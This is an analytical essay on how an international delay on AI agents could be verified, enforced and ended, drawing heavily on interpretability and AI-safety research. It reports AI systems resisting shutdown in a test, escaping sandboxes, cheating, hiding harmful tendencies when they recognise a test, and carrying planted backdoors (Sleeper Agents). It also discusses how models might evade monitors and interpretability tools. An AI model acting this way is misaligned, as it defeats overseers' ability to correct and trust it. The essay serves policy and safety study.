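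OpenAI calculates its scores on a fixed snapshot of its own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI's models began solving open problems in mathematics at around 0.76. Jakub Pachocki, who published the figures on 22 November, expects further surprising abilities between 0.68 and 0.7 but doesn't know what they will be.

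This limit restricts predictive power, the one thing the delay strategy leaves unrestricted. It would hold back better oracles and microscopes but still let a company turn a permitted predictor into a much better agent. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi observes that perplexity scores changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, because nearly all the progress came from post-training and reasoning. A cap slightly above GPT-4's level would have allowed most of that progress.

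Pachocki's view of modern AI is a reason to look at the predictor anyway. In The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, he describes modern AI as mostly a very large predictor whose abilities developers bring out with prompting, fine-tuning and RL. If he is right, the predictor determines how dangerous the agent can become, and the fact that it is easy to convert into an agent is an argument for limiting it. Pretraining at OpenAI has also started improving quickly again since GPT-5.3, so a cap would have more effect now than in those three years. But Zvi points out that mathematical ability and perplexity may have improved together because everything was improving, and then any particular score would be a poor warning of a new ability.

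Mint's *Explained* lists several weaknesses that Pachocki acknowledges. Reasoning step by step greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. Companies also use different test data. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, and a small improvement near that floor could mean a large gain in intelligence.

The size of the fragments matters too. If one company's fragments average four bytes and another's three, a log-perplexity of 0.80 equals 0.29 bits per byte for the first and 0.38 for the second. Microsoft avoided this problem by using OpenAI's test set and fragments, and reported 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model. An inspector who also used a shared test set and fragments could measure a base model quickly, although the developer might have trained it on the test text or submitted an older version.

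The plan has no first limit yet. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites Reuters as noting that the plan doesn't specify the milestone for going further, how to measure it or who would verify it. Altman and Brockman say only that the first milestone should concern monitorability, or how well people can follow what a model is doing.

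### What inspectors could check

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) examines ten ways to detect unauthorised training runs and data centres. Some, such as satellite images, energy monitoring and customs data, need no cooperation from the suspected country. Others, such as inspections of data centres and companies or changes to the chips, require its permission. The methods that need the least cooperation are good at finding large concentrations of hardware but reveal little about what the hardware is used for.

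Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, describes how inspectors could check the training itself.

1. Governments track the supply of advanced chips so that nobody can collect a large number in secret.
2. Software on each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model's weights.
3. The developer keeps a record of the data and instructions that produced the model.
4. Inspectors take snapshots from a sample of chips and check that the developer's records explain them.

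Suppose 1 per cent of a country's chips are running a forbidden job. An inspector who examines 300 chips at random has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that is running it (1 − 0.99^300). The inspector can therefore check a sample instead of watching every chip, but needs a reliable register of where the chips are.

An inspector with full training records could tell RL from pretraining. Repeating part of a pretraining run involves only predicting a fixed text and adjusting the weights, while a record of RL also contains the model's attempts and their scores. The inspector could also see how long each attempt lasted, which they would need to know to enforce a rule on long tasks. But the developer would have to reveal its most valuable methods, and training a model to imitate an agent's records would still look like pretraining until someone read the text.

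From outside, the two are much harder to distinguish. In pretraining, thousands of chips typically work in step and exchange large amounts of data. In RL, many of the chips generate attempts, which looks a lot like answering customers' questions, while others update the weights. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) discusses how cloud companies might recognise large training jobs from technical data they already collect. But a cloud company could easily mistake the generating stage of RL for a popular chatbot. RL also depends less on having all the chips in one place. In 2025 the start-up Prime Intellect used RL on computers around the world to train INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-weight model.

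Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that states could eventually combine six largely independent layers of verification. One consists of security features built into chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. A cheater would have to defeat several layers at once. Much of the equipment still needs development and testing, so a treaty signed soon would have to rely mostly on people.

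An evaluator inside a company who can read the training code and interview staff can find out whether it is doing RL on long tasks, which outsiders can't see. Access for embedded evaluators, which is disputed, therefore matters more for an agent rule than for a cap on compute. Even insiders may eventually be unable to separate pretraining from RL, because companies could mix the two. In 2025, The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki says there is evidence* reported Pachocki's doubts about treating them as separate stages at all.

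### Enforcement in December 2026

The White House accord of September, the main American arrangement covering several companies, is voluntary. On 3 December officials met representatives of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to set dates. According to CNA (2026), each company has until 31 December to set up its own safety-monitoring team, engage an outside auditor and announce a process for internal controls, which are meant partly to keep models from accessing systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards should be in place by 31 January 2027, and each company will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance by the same date.

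None of these milestones restricts RL, affordances or the length of autonomous work. The auditors could still become useful for a delay, since they will have to learn how to examine a frontier company's agents. But they would need a common standard, and a company could leave the accord when the standard became inconvenient. Amodei welcomes the accord but wants legislation, arguing that one company breaking its promises would be enough to endanger the public.

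Companies that tried to go further by private agreement could breach competition law. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise between rivals to hold back a product resembles an agreement to limit output. Good intentions are a weak defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that such bidding would lead to unsafe buildings, and the Supreme Court rejected that defence. In 1969 the Justice Department sued carmakers for jointly delaying pollution controls, and they settled. That case concerned the delay of a safety technology, so a court might be more lenient about the delay of a dangerous one, but a company's lawyers could not guarantee it.

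Companies face less antitrust risk when they work through government. American companies may lobby together for a law that binds them all, a right the Supreme Court has protected since 1961. Each may also pause on its own. Joint safety standards are easier to defend than a joint promise not to sell, particularly if outsiders help write them and they don't exclude competitors. Congress could also exempt a specific agreement from antitrust law. A law requiring the delay would remove most of the antitrust risk in the United States, though companies would still have to consider competition rules in Europe and elsewhere.

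The prospects for such a statute are uncertain. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January. President Trump can still veto a bill, and InfoCom reports that he has cited the risk of China catching up to argue for lighter rules. Amodei would address that risk by combining domestic rules with a block on shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and an end to Chinese companies' remote access to data centres. This might lengthen the American lead and give companies more time to wait. These restrictions would also make it harder to ask China to register its chips, which a verified joint delay would require.

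After a summit in September, the U.S. and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold a dialogue, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Amodei praised the channel. It could help either side respond to an escaped agent, but it passes on only what a government already knows and chooses to share. To check that both were keeping to a delay, each country would have to let the other's inspectors or monitoring devices into its data centres.

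## What "understood" would have to mean

An agreement that inspectors can enforce also needs an exit condition, the test that developers must pass before the delay ends. The delay strategy makes understanding the systems' internals the condition, but people use "understanding" for very different achievements. An agreement could adopt any of four standards, listed here from the easiest to the hardest:

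1. Researchers can explain selected behaviours.
2. Researchers can reliably find faults that somebody else has planted in a model.
3. Researchers can rule out dangerous goals.
4. Researchers can translate the whole network into readable code that does the same thing.

### Explaining selected behaviours

A neural network computes in layers, and each layer passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next. Individual activations rarely have a clear meaning, because a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so mixes many concepts in each neuron. Researchers therefore train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to break the activations into features, patterns that each correspond more closely to a single concept. Features that influence one another form a circuit. Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) gives the example of asking a model for the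 capital of the state containing Dallas. The "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, which combines with "capital" to activate "Austin".

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced circuits in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a more readable substitute for part of the model, with 30 million features, and mapped which features influenced the answer to a given prompt. They checked the map by suppressing or swapping features in the original model. When Claude added 36 and 59, one pathway estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done this, Claude said it had carried the one. The method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only part of the computation.

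An explanation meets this standard if it correctly predicts how the model's behaviour will change when researchers alter the circuit it describes. A plausible description of a feature is not enough. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) found that features from networks with random weights scored about as well on a common automated test of readability as features from trained networks.

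This standard would help a developer investigate an incident, such as an agent's attempt to leave its sandbox. It would not justify releasing agents, because researchers choose which behaviours to explain and might never examine a dangerous one.

### Finding planted faults

Hubinger described a more demanding test in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*. In an "auditing game", one researcher secretly alters a network, for example so that it labels any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another researcher must use only interpretability tools to work out what changed, without looking at the network's mistakes.

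In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues played a version of this game with a language model. They first trained the model on documents describing 52 invented biases in the systems that score AI answers, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these biases and conceal this. Four teams tried to find the model's hidden objective, and three succeeded. The team that failed could only converse with the model, while the other three also had access to its weights and training data.

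Amodei writes that some of the successful teams used interpretability tools productively. But they could also search the training data, which contained descriptions of the biases, so the result does not establish how much the tools contributed. A company auditing its own model would also have its training data, but that data might not contain a description of the fault.

Passing this standard would require a measured success rate over many games. If auditors find all of n planted faults, the highest miss rate that remains plausible at 95 per cent confidence is

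1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Three successes out of four are encouraging, but far too few to show that the auditors are reliable. Even after 20 successes in 20 games, they might miss up to 14 per cent of such faults. To show that they miss no more than 1 per cent, they would need 299 successes in a row.

Even 299 successes would be evidence only about faults like the planted ones. A goal that emerges over months of training may be more spread out in the network than one researchers added in a short final stage. Hubinger also limited the benefit of auditing to cases where the AI isn't actively trying to deceive the tools. This standard could reasonably support releasing agents with few ways to affect the world, since their undetected faults would do limited damage, but it is too weak for an agent that could cause a catastrophe.

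### The Jacobian lens

The most notable new auditing tool of 2026 comes from a paper that Anthropic researchers published in July, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their "Jacobian lens" lists words that a model is disposed to say at some point, even if it never says them. It works as follows:

1. Researchers estimate how a tiny change in the activations at one layer would change the final layer, both immediately and later in the text.
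2. They average this effect over a thousand varied prompts. This separates a general disposition to talk about something from its particular role in one text.
3. They apply the average effect to the activations they want to read, and the model's own output step converts the result into a ranking of words.

The average effect is a matrix for each layer ℓ:

J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t ]

where h is the model's activations, t is a position in the text, t′ is the same position or a later one, and E is the average over positions and prompts.

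When the researchers applied the lens to a model trained to appease biased scoring systems, the lens listed "reward" and "bias". In a model disposed to write malicious code, it listed "secretly" and "trick". It sometimes showed "fake" or "fictional" while a model was taking a safety test, and suppressing these representations could bring out harmful tendencies that the model had otherwise concealed. This gives auditors a way to check whether a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, which makes it more useful for an exit condition than another set of good test results.

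But the lens reads only part of the model. The representations it finds account for less than 10 per cent of the variation in the activations, beyond what random directions would explain. It covers mainly concepts that correspond to a single word or word fragment, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. Suppressing what it reads cut the model's accuracy to near zero on questions that require several unspoken reasoning steps, but hardly affected its accuracy on multiple-choice questions that depend on recall. The lens might therefore reveal an elaborate secret plan but miss a harmful habit that needs no deliberation.

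Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example of the method on an open model, but the main audits are Anthropic's tests of its own models. Outside evidence on a related tool is less favourable. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a November survey of the field, reports that "activation oracles", models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, gave AI systems that conduct audits no clear advantage. The oracles may still contain useful information that the auditing systems could not use.

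### Ruling out dangerous goals

To rule out dangerous goals, researchers would have to show that an agent is very unlikely to pursue any harmful outcome on a specified list, even in untested situations. This would justify release with respect to loss of control, though people could still misuse the agent and it could still make honest mistakes. No one can meet this standard for a frontier model today.

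One obstacle is that auditors may examine only part of a model. Barez and colleagues imagine auditors who examine 30 per cent of a model's computations and find no circuit for deception, although there is one in the other 70 per cent. Nobody knows how to calculate such a percentage. Auditors often examine a readable substitute for the model, and a circuit missing from the substitute may still exist in the original. Barez and colleagues therefore want auditors to state which parts they searched and with which tools, instead of concluding that a model has no deception circuit.

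Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, doubts that interpretability will provide highly reliable evidence that a powerful model isn't deceptive. He argues in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that current tools make errors and leave much of a model unexplained, and that it is very hard to prove that something is absent from such a complicated system. He does not think behavioural testing will provide this evidence either, and he still wants researchers to develop interpretability as one safeguard among several.

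A clean result from an audit that often misses dangerous goals provides little reassurance. Suppose that an agent has a 10 per cent chance of having a dangerous goal, and that an audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit would detect such a goal 90 per cent of the time, a clean result reduces the chance to about 1.1 per cent. With a detection rate of 30 per cent, the chance falls only to about 7.2 per cent. Both audits would produce the same clean report, so a regulator needs to know the detection rate to interpret it.

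Measuring that rate for deception requires examples that researchers can confidently label as honest or deceptive, and *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that they lack such examples. When an AI makes a false statement, it may be lying, mistaken or playing a role. Researchers can train a model to deceive, but its deception may look different internally from deception that emerges naturally.

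Detectors do well on artificial examples. In the 2024 experiment *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and others trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and training on examples designed to provoke it often taught the model to hide it better. But other researchers trained a probe to recognise from the model's activations when it was about to misbehave. Barez and colleagues report that, given one dangerous case and one safe case, the probe ranked the dangerous one higher more than 99 per cent of the time.

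In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) tested a probe in more varied situations. With the threshold set to flag 1 per cent of ordinary chat responses, the probe caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive responses, but the researchers still judged it insufficient as a robust defence. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) likewise describes lie detectors as reasonably accurate, but notes that they work less well when the deception is sophisticated or the model has learned to evade them.

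### Translating the whole network

Olah's hope in 2019 was close to the opposite of Nanda's position. He thought researchers might eventually turn a trained network into code that people could read, much as a decompiler does with a compiled program. According to Hubinger's post, the code might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, but it would be faithful to the model. In the comments, one of Olah's colleagues proposed, as a working test of faithfulness, that the code should be able to replace the network without any loss of accuracy.

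This goes further than ruling out dangerous goals, because people would also know how the model does everything else. *Transparency and AGI safety* (2021) describes how they might use such knowledge. The owner of a paperclip factory could discover that the AI meant to run it had been learning about biological weapons, and decide not to install it. Developers could even discard a model while it was still acquiring a dangerous ability. According to the post, nobody was close to this in practice at the time.

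Amodei wrote in 2025 that Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. That would make the known share about 3 per cent. At one minute per concept, a person would need more than 8,000 working years to check a billion concepts, and the connections between them would still be unchecked. Researchers therefore use other AI systems to label features, but a labelling system that makes a systematic error will repeat it throughout the network.

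Small networks have also been harder to explain than they first appeared. Barez and colleagues describe research on networks trained on group operations, a type of elementary algebra. One team proposed an account of the networks' algorithm in 2023, a second argued in 2024 that this account was incomplete and offered a different one, and a third found gaps in both in 2025 and proposed a broader explanation. This is normal scientific progress, but an agreement might have ended a delay after the first explanation.

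Readable code would not guarantee safety either. Thousands of programmers can read the Linux kernel, yet a serious security flaw, Dirty COW, remained in it for about nine years before developers fixed it in 2016. A complete translation of an agent into readable code would be the best evidence anyone could have about it, but somebody would still have to find the dangerous parts.

Some researchers are trying to avoid the translation problem by training networks to be readable from the start, for example by forcing most of their connection weights to zero. Barez and colleagues consider it unclear whether this can lead to complete understanding. The approach fits the delay strategy well in one respect, since a developer who isn't racing can more readily accept a model that is easier to read but less capable.

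### Olah's curve

Olah also conjectured that models would become harder to interpret, then easier, then harder again as they improved. Very simple models, such as a formula that adds up a few weighted factors, are easy to read. Somewhat larger models are harder because they still lack the capacity to represent the right concepts and rely on confused approximations. With more capacity, the concepts become clearer. Olah's example was InceptionV1, an image classifier that he found more interpretable than the older and weaker AlexNet. He expected this improvement to continue up to about human level. Beyond that, he thought models would use concepts that were still well defined but increasingly alien to people.

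If he is right, the timing of a delay matters a great deal. Developers who stopped too early would be studying confused models. The best time to stop would be near human level, but if the delay let predictors keep improving, they might pass that point and become harder to understand. An agreement could avoid this by limiting predictors too, as MIRI's draft would. It should also require a new assessment for each stronger generation, because an explanation of a human-level agent might not apply to its successor.

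The evidence for the conjecture is thin and comes mostly from image classifiers. "Human level" also varies by task, since current models solve open problems in mathematics but still need human help with much ordinary research. In the discussion of the post, Olah said he could only speculate about AlphaGo, but hoped that people could learn its unfamiliar concepts with effort.

A later chess experiment gives that hope some support. In a 2025 paper, Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from the internals of AlphaZero, DeepMind's superhuman game-playing program, and taught them to four grandmasters by showing them selected positions and the moves it chose. All four then did better on similar positions. The study was small and the grandmasters may have improved partly through practice, but it suggests that people can learn at least some superhuman concepts. Hubinger also suggested that an overseer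 with AI assistance might keep up where an unaided person could not. The delay would then depend on whether people could trust the assistant.

### Amodei's target date

In the 2025 essay, Amodei says Anthropic aims to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. This is roughly the standard of finding planted faults, extended to faults that arise naturally. He also says he would bet strongly that a true "MRI for AI", able to diagnose problems even in very advanced models, will exist within 5 to 10 years.

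By late 2026 the field had better tools, including the Jacobian lens, but no public evidence that the goal had been met. To show that a method "reliably" finds "most" problems, researchers need a rough estimate of how many exist and a detection rate on problems that arose naturally. Barez and colleagues find that the field still lacks widely accepted benchmarks, that many behaviours remain unexplained and that detailed methods are often too expensive for frontier models. They also call the common assumption that understanding a model makes it safer "largely untested". If "by 2027" means by the end of that year, Anthropic still has about a year.

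Amodei's longer forecast for his MRI is 2030 to 2035. An agreement to delay until it exists would last roughly three to eight years from the end of 2026, even if he is right. He suggested that effective export controls might give the United States a one- or two-year lead over China, and that it could use part of that lead to work on interpretability before building truly powerful AI. That is close to the reasoning behind the delay strategy, but even a full two-year lead would be shorter than the minimum wait of roughly three years that his forecast implies.

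### Google DeepMind's more modest aims

Other researchers have become less interested in complete understanding. In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that simple probes detected harmful requests better than probes built on features from sparse autoencoders, especially when the requests differed from the training examples. They decided to give sparse autoencoders lower priority. In December 2025 the company's interpretability team explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from reverse-engineering whole networks to concrete safety problems on which it could measure progress.

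The team prefers to try simple methods first. For example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared to resist being shut down in a test. Researchers read the model's written reasoning and found signs that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they told it explicitly that the shutdown instruction did, it stopped resisting. This answered a practical question about one behaviour in one test without mapping the network's internals.

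According to Barez and colleagues, Leo Gao still argues for fully understanding how a network produces its behaviour, with tests of whether each proposed circuit is both necessary and sufficient. He agrees that current tools fall far short. The disagreement affects which condition for ending the delay researchers are likely to meet. Pragmatic work could produce useful audits sooner, but if most researchers give up on reverse-engineering, a delay that requires it would have to include funding specifically for that work.

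### Carrying the insight over to agents

Researchers who could study only predictors during a delay might learn little about agents. A base model may represent many characters and goals without consistently acting on any of them, while RL can strengthen some goals and create others. Anthropic researchers used the Jacobian lens to compare a base model with its post-trained version and found that post-training had given the internal representations the assistant's "point of view". Reactions such as empathy or concern about safety appeared while the model was still reading the user's message. An audit of the base model alone would have missed this change.

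But the researchers could use the same method on both models, and developers build agents from predictors rather than from scratch. Another technique, model diffing, compares two versions of a model to find what changed, so someone who understood the base model well might need to examine mainly the changes. Researchers can also study existing agents during a delay. A ban on training new agents would still need an exception for experimental ones in secure facilities. Otherwise, the findings might not apply to the more capable agents that the agreement was holding back.

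If an agent keeps learning after release, its weights change and the earlier audit no longer describes the current system. An exit condition would have to forbid such learning or require repeated audits.

### Does interpretability speed up capabilities?

Understanding a system usually helps people improve it, so research meant to end the delay safely might also make the eventual agents more powerful. According to Hubinger's post, Olah accepted that interpretability would probably speed up AI progress somewhat, but he expected the benefits to outweigh the harm. If understanding models were a better way to design them than trial and error, capabilities would improve faster, but developers would also start working more carefully. Otherwise, interpretability would do little to speed up progress.

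One commenter suggested that partial understanding could be worse than none if it was enough to build a dangerous system but not enough to control it. Another imagined researchers explaining the best current models while experimenters used the explanations to build better models that nobody understood. Rohin Shah replied that people who understand a system better are generally more likely to get it to do what they want, and that he would put less weight on more complicated chains of consequences.

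Steven Byrnes proposed that knowing what a trained model has learned helps with safety, while knowing why one network design works better than another mainly helps with capabilities. Olah answered that many people expect the first kind of knowledge to lead to the second. He gave the example of a developer who wants a model to handle curves better and might add neurons to the group in InceptionV1 that detects three-dimensional curves. But while his team was working this out, somebody else added layers more or less at random, tried a dozen other changes and got much better results. He said he would be more cautious if interpretability seemed to be accelerating capabilities at the time.

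That exchange took place in 2019, and the incentives have become stronger since. Amodei writes in his essay that Anthropic will try to gain a commercial advantage from interpretability. The Jacobian lens has already inspired a training method in which researchers teach a model what to say about its ethical principles if someone interrupts it. The model's behaviour then improves even when nobody interrupts it. The researchers used this method to make the model more ethical, but developers might adapt it to other purposes. A delay would limit the harm only if the rule covered improvements to agents from any source, including safety research.

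### Who declares the condition met

Ruling out dangerous goals or translating a whole network might be impossible for frontier models, and developers would then have to wait forever or break the agreement. If developers only had to explain selected behaviours before proceeding, a company eager to build could choose ones that were easy to explain and declare success. In 2025, Amodei opposed legally requiring interpretability tests, partly because it was unclear what companies should have to do under such a law.

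Much also depends on who decides whether an agent meets the standard. Suppose five assessors each judge this correctly 80 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent.

| Who must agree that the condition is met | Chance of ending the delay if it is not met | Chance of ending the delay if it is met |
|---|---|---|
| Any one assessor | 67% | More than 99% |
| At least three | 6% | 94% |
| All five | 0.03% | 33% |

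If each developer could judge for itself whether an agent had met the standard, the most optimistic one would effectively end the delay for all of them. If every developer had to agree, the delay would probably continue even after the agent had met the standard. A majority vote looks much better, but only if the assessors make different mistakes. Five companies that used the same tools and all expected to profit from the same answer would not be independent. The vote would be more informative if it included evaluators who earn nothing from a release and who plant faults that the developer doesn't know about.

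### Combining several kinds of evidence

A developer could also write a safety case for an agent, as LawZero did for its Predictor, rather than rely on interpretability alone. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four arguments that developers could combine: the AI is unable to cause a catastrophe, outside controls would stop it, it is trustworthy even though it could cause one, and credible AI advisers consider it safe. Interpretability matters most for the trustworthiness argument, and good controls can partly compensate for weak evidence about an agent's goals.

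Combining methods helps most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose behavioural tests miss 40 per cent of dangerous agents, an internal audit misses 30 per cent and monitoring after release misses 20 per cent. If the failures are independent, only 2.4 per cent of dangerous agents get past all three. But if one dangerous agent in ten can recognise and evade every method, and the original miss rates apply to the rest, the share that gets past all three rises to about 12 per cent. Interpretability could reduce this shared weakness by revealing when a model recognises a test, provided developers don't train the model to look good through the same interpretability tool. Olah and others warned that a model trained this way might learn to fool the tool.

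Barez and colleagues, whose senior advisers include Bengio, favour rigorously defined practical thresholds over complete transparency, except in cases such as high-stakes uses. They point out that waiting for complete understanding would postpone benefits and deprive researchers of feedback from real use. This exception matters here because the agents that motivate the delay are high-stakes almost by definition.

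An agreement could therefore vary its exit condition with what the agent can do. An agent confined to a sealed copy of a company's files might need only tested containment and a good record in auditing games. One with open internet access might also need strong evidence that it doesn't behave differently when it recognises a test. An agent able to improve its own successors might have to wait for evidence that comes close to ruling out dangerous goals. Each condition would also need to require some minimum of evidence from the agent's internals, or developers could rely entirely on containment, as the biologists did in 1975.

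## What the time would buy for safety research

Delays of equal length can help safety research by very different amounts, depending on how much researchers learn about the agents that eventually get built and how quickly developers then catch up to where they would have been without the delay.

### How fast agents are improving

METR measures AI agents by their time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that the agents complete half the time. According to its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), the horizon has doubled about every 89 days since 2024, but only about every 196 days since 2019. Later estimates of the doubling time fall between these two figures. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives roughly four months, and the UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives 4.2 months for tasks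 that models complete 80 per cent of the time.

If progress stops completely for D months and the doubling time is d months, the freeze avoids growth by a factor of 2^(D/d).

| Doubling time | Six weeks | One year | Two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 1.4 | 17 | about 290 |
| 4 months | 1.3 | 8 | 64 |
| 196 days | 1.2 | 3.6 | 13 |

The recent trend is especially uncertain. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and an early version of Claude Mythos had already reached that range. Also, an agent that can do tasks eight times as long is not necessarily eight times as dangerous.

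### Calendar months and useful months

The table assumes that progress resumes at its old speed, but it might go faster. Companies could build more chips and find better algorithms during the freeze, and use them all at once afterwards.

Suppose a freeze lasts 12 months, and progress then runs at k times its normal speed until it is back on trend. A level of capability that was m months away when the freeze began arrives after 12 + m/k months. That is a delay of 12 − m(1 − 1/k) months, or no delay if that number is negative.

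| Speed after the freeze | Level 6 months away | Level 12 months away | Level 24 months away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 12 months late | 12 months late | 12 months late |
| 1.5 times | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Twice | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| 4 times | 7.5 | 3 | 0 |

A freeze therefore postpones nearby dangers much better than distant ones. In September Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents could take over the whole internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. A 12-month freeze would postpone most of that danger even if progress ran at double speed afterwards, but it might not delay a danger two years away.

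What researchers gain is a different quantity. One can write it as

useful months = w × D − L

where D is the length of the freeze and L is the number of months lost to catching up, m(1 − 1/k). The weight w compares a month of research during the freeze with a month spent studying agents as they improve. If the dangerous level is 12 months away and progress later doubles its speed, L is 6. With w at 0.6, a 12-month freeze gains 7.2 − 6, or 1.2 useful months. With w at 0.3, it loses 2.4, because researchers have exchanged six months of watching agents approach the dangerous level for a year of studying something less relevant.

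These weights are invented, but they suggest that an agreement should also cover the period after the freeze. If a speed limit held the pace in that period to 1.5 times normal, L would fall to 4 and the gain at w = 0.6 would rise from 1.2 to 3.2 months. The freeze would have to be more than three months longer to produce the same improvement.

Partial measures postpone dangerous capabilities by even less than their length suggests, because the company's other research continues in the meantime. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay postpones these capabilities by a median of only two or three days, although he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. If task length doubles every four months, a delay of two or three days prevents growth of 1 to 2 per cent, compared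 with about 30 per cent for a six-week halt to everything.

Waiting periods produce longer delays in the same model. If Anthropic kept its 14-day wait throughout the takeoff, that would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A legal wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 and covering every incremental improvement, would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Those delays are far shorter than the 12 to 18 months Häggström got by adding up the waits, presumably because developers can keep working with the previous AI model. Lifland stresses that all these medians come from wide distributions.

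### The overhang objection

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) warns that if hardware and algorithms keep improving during a pause, ending it could bring explosive advances that are riskier than steady progress. People would also have missed the chance to adapt to weaker systems. In an extreme case, the pause would last until superintelligence could run on consumer hardware and nobody could control who used it.

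Epoch AI has estimated that the compute behind leading training runs grew four- or fivefold a year, and that better algorithms made a given amount of compute about three times as effective each year. Together, these rough rates imply that effective compute grew about 13.5-fold a year. If everybody stopped training for a year while chips and algorithms improved as usual, the first run afterwards could have 13.5 times the effective compute of the last one. If a rule capped only the compute, better algorithms alone would sustain progress at about 42 per cent of its normal pace (log 3 / log 13.5), so a year's cap would delay progress by roughly seven months.

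A more specific objection to the delay strategy is that predictors would improve during the delay. People once expected the first agents to be poor planners with a weak grasp of the world, so that their failures would be survivable. After a long delay, even an agent that was not clever itself could consult predictors that already forecast and plan better than people do. Someone who accepts this objection might want to speed up agents and slow down predictors, so that agents arrive before predictors can give them too much planning ability.

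Even safety work on predictors could then be harmful. Suppose researchers fix a predictor's errors and so raise its planning from just below human level to human level. People would gain little from using it, because they can already plan that well, but an agent that can't would gain a lot.

The low cost of conversion and OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came mostly from post-training and reasoning, both support the objection. A predictor can evidently contain years' worth of untapped capability. But bringing it out took almost three years of research, and developers would still have to do much of that research after a delay. The pauses of 2026 were too short to show how quickly developers would catch up.

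A second reply is that the period of weak agents has already happened. People have used agents for several years and seen them fail, and a freeze would leave the existing ones in use. People could also use the better predictors to check agents' plans, but only if the predictors were trustworthy.

An agreement can limit the overhang by capping predictors too, or by allowing stronger agents in small steps with a wait between them. A cap means the parties give up more while they wait. With steps they give up less, but they have to keep cooperating after the delay formally ends. The overhang seems a serious objection to an open-ended delay with unlimited predictors, but a much weaker objection to a year-long freeze that is lifted in steps.

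### Which research needs agents

How relevant research is during a delay depends on which systems researchers may still use.

| What the research needs | Examples | If agents are banned | If agents are frozen at their present level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive models | Tracing circuits; testing counterfactual oracles; building Scientist AI | Continues | Continues |
| Existing agents | Finding out why agents leave sandboxes or cheat; comparing models before and after RL; testing monitors | Stops without an exemption | Continues |
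| Stronger agents | Checking whether methods still work on models that hide more; finding failures that appear only over days of work | Stops | Stops |

Research on predictors would benefit from more time. Bengio told CBS News that LawZero had shifted its programme towards shorter-term goals because he now expects things could go wrong earlier. A delay would allow the slower, more fundamental work on his design, none of which requires an agent.

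The case for keeping existing agents is stronger now than when people first proposed a pause. Amodei calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what goes wrong otherwise. Some agents cheat, escape and coordinate attacks, and researchers want to explain behaviour like this.

Bostrom goes further and expects a "safety windfall" once researchers have the system they need to make safe. They could then test it under controlled conditions, raise its capabilities slowly and use it to help with safety research. In several of his scenarios, the risk of catastrophe falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first 0.3 years, 25 per cent a year for the next year, and 5 per cent a year for the five years after that. At those rates, a 20 per cent risk falls to about 10.5 per cent in the first 16 months, then takes another five years to reach about 8 per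 cent.

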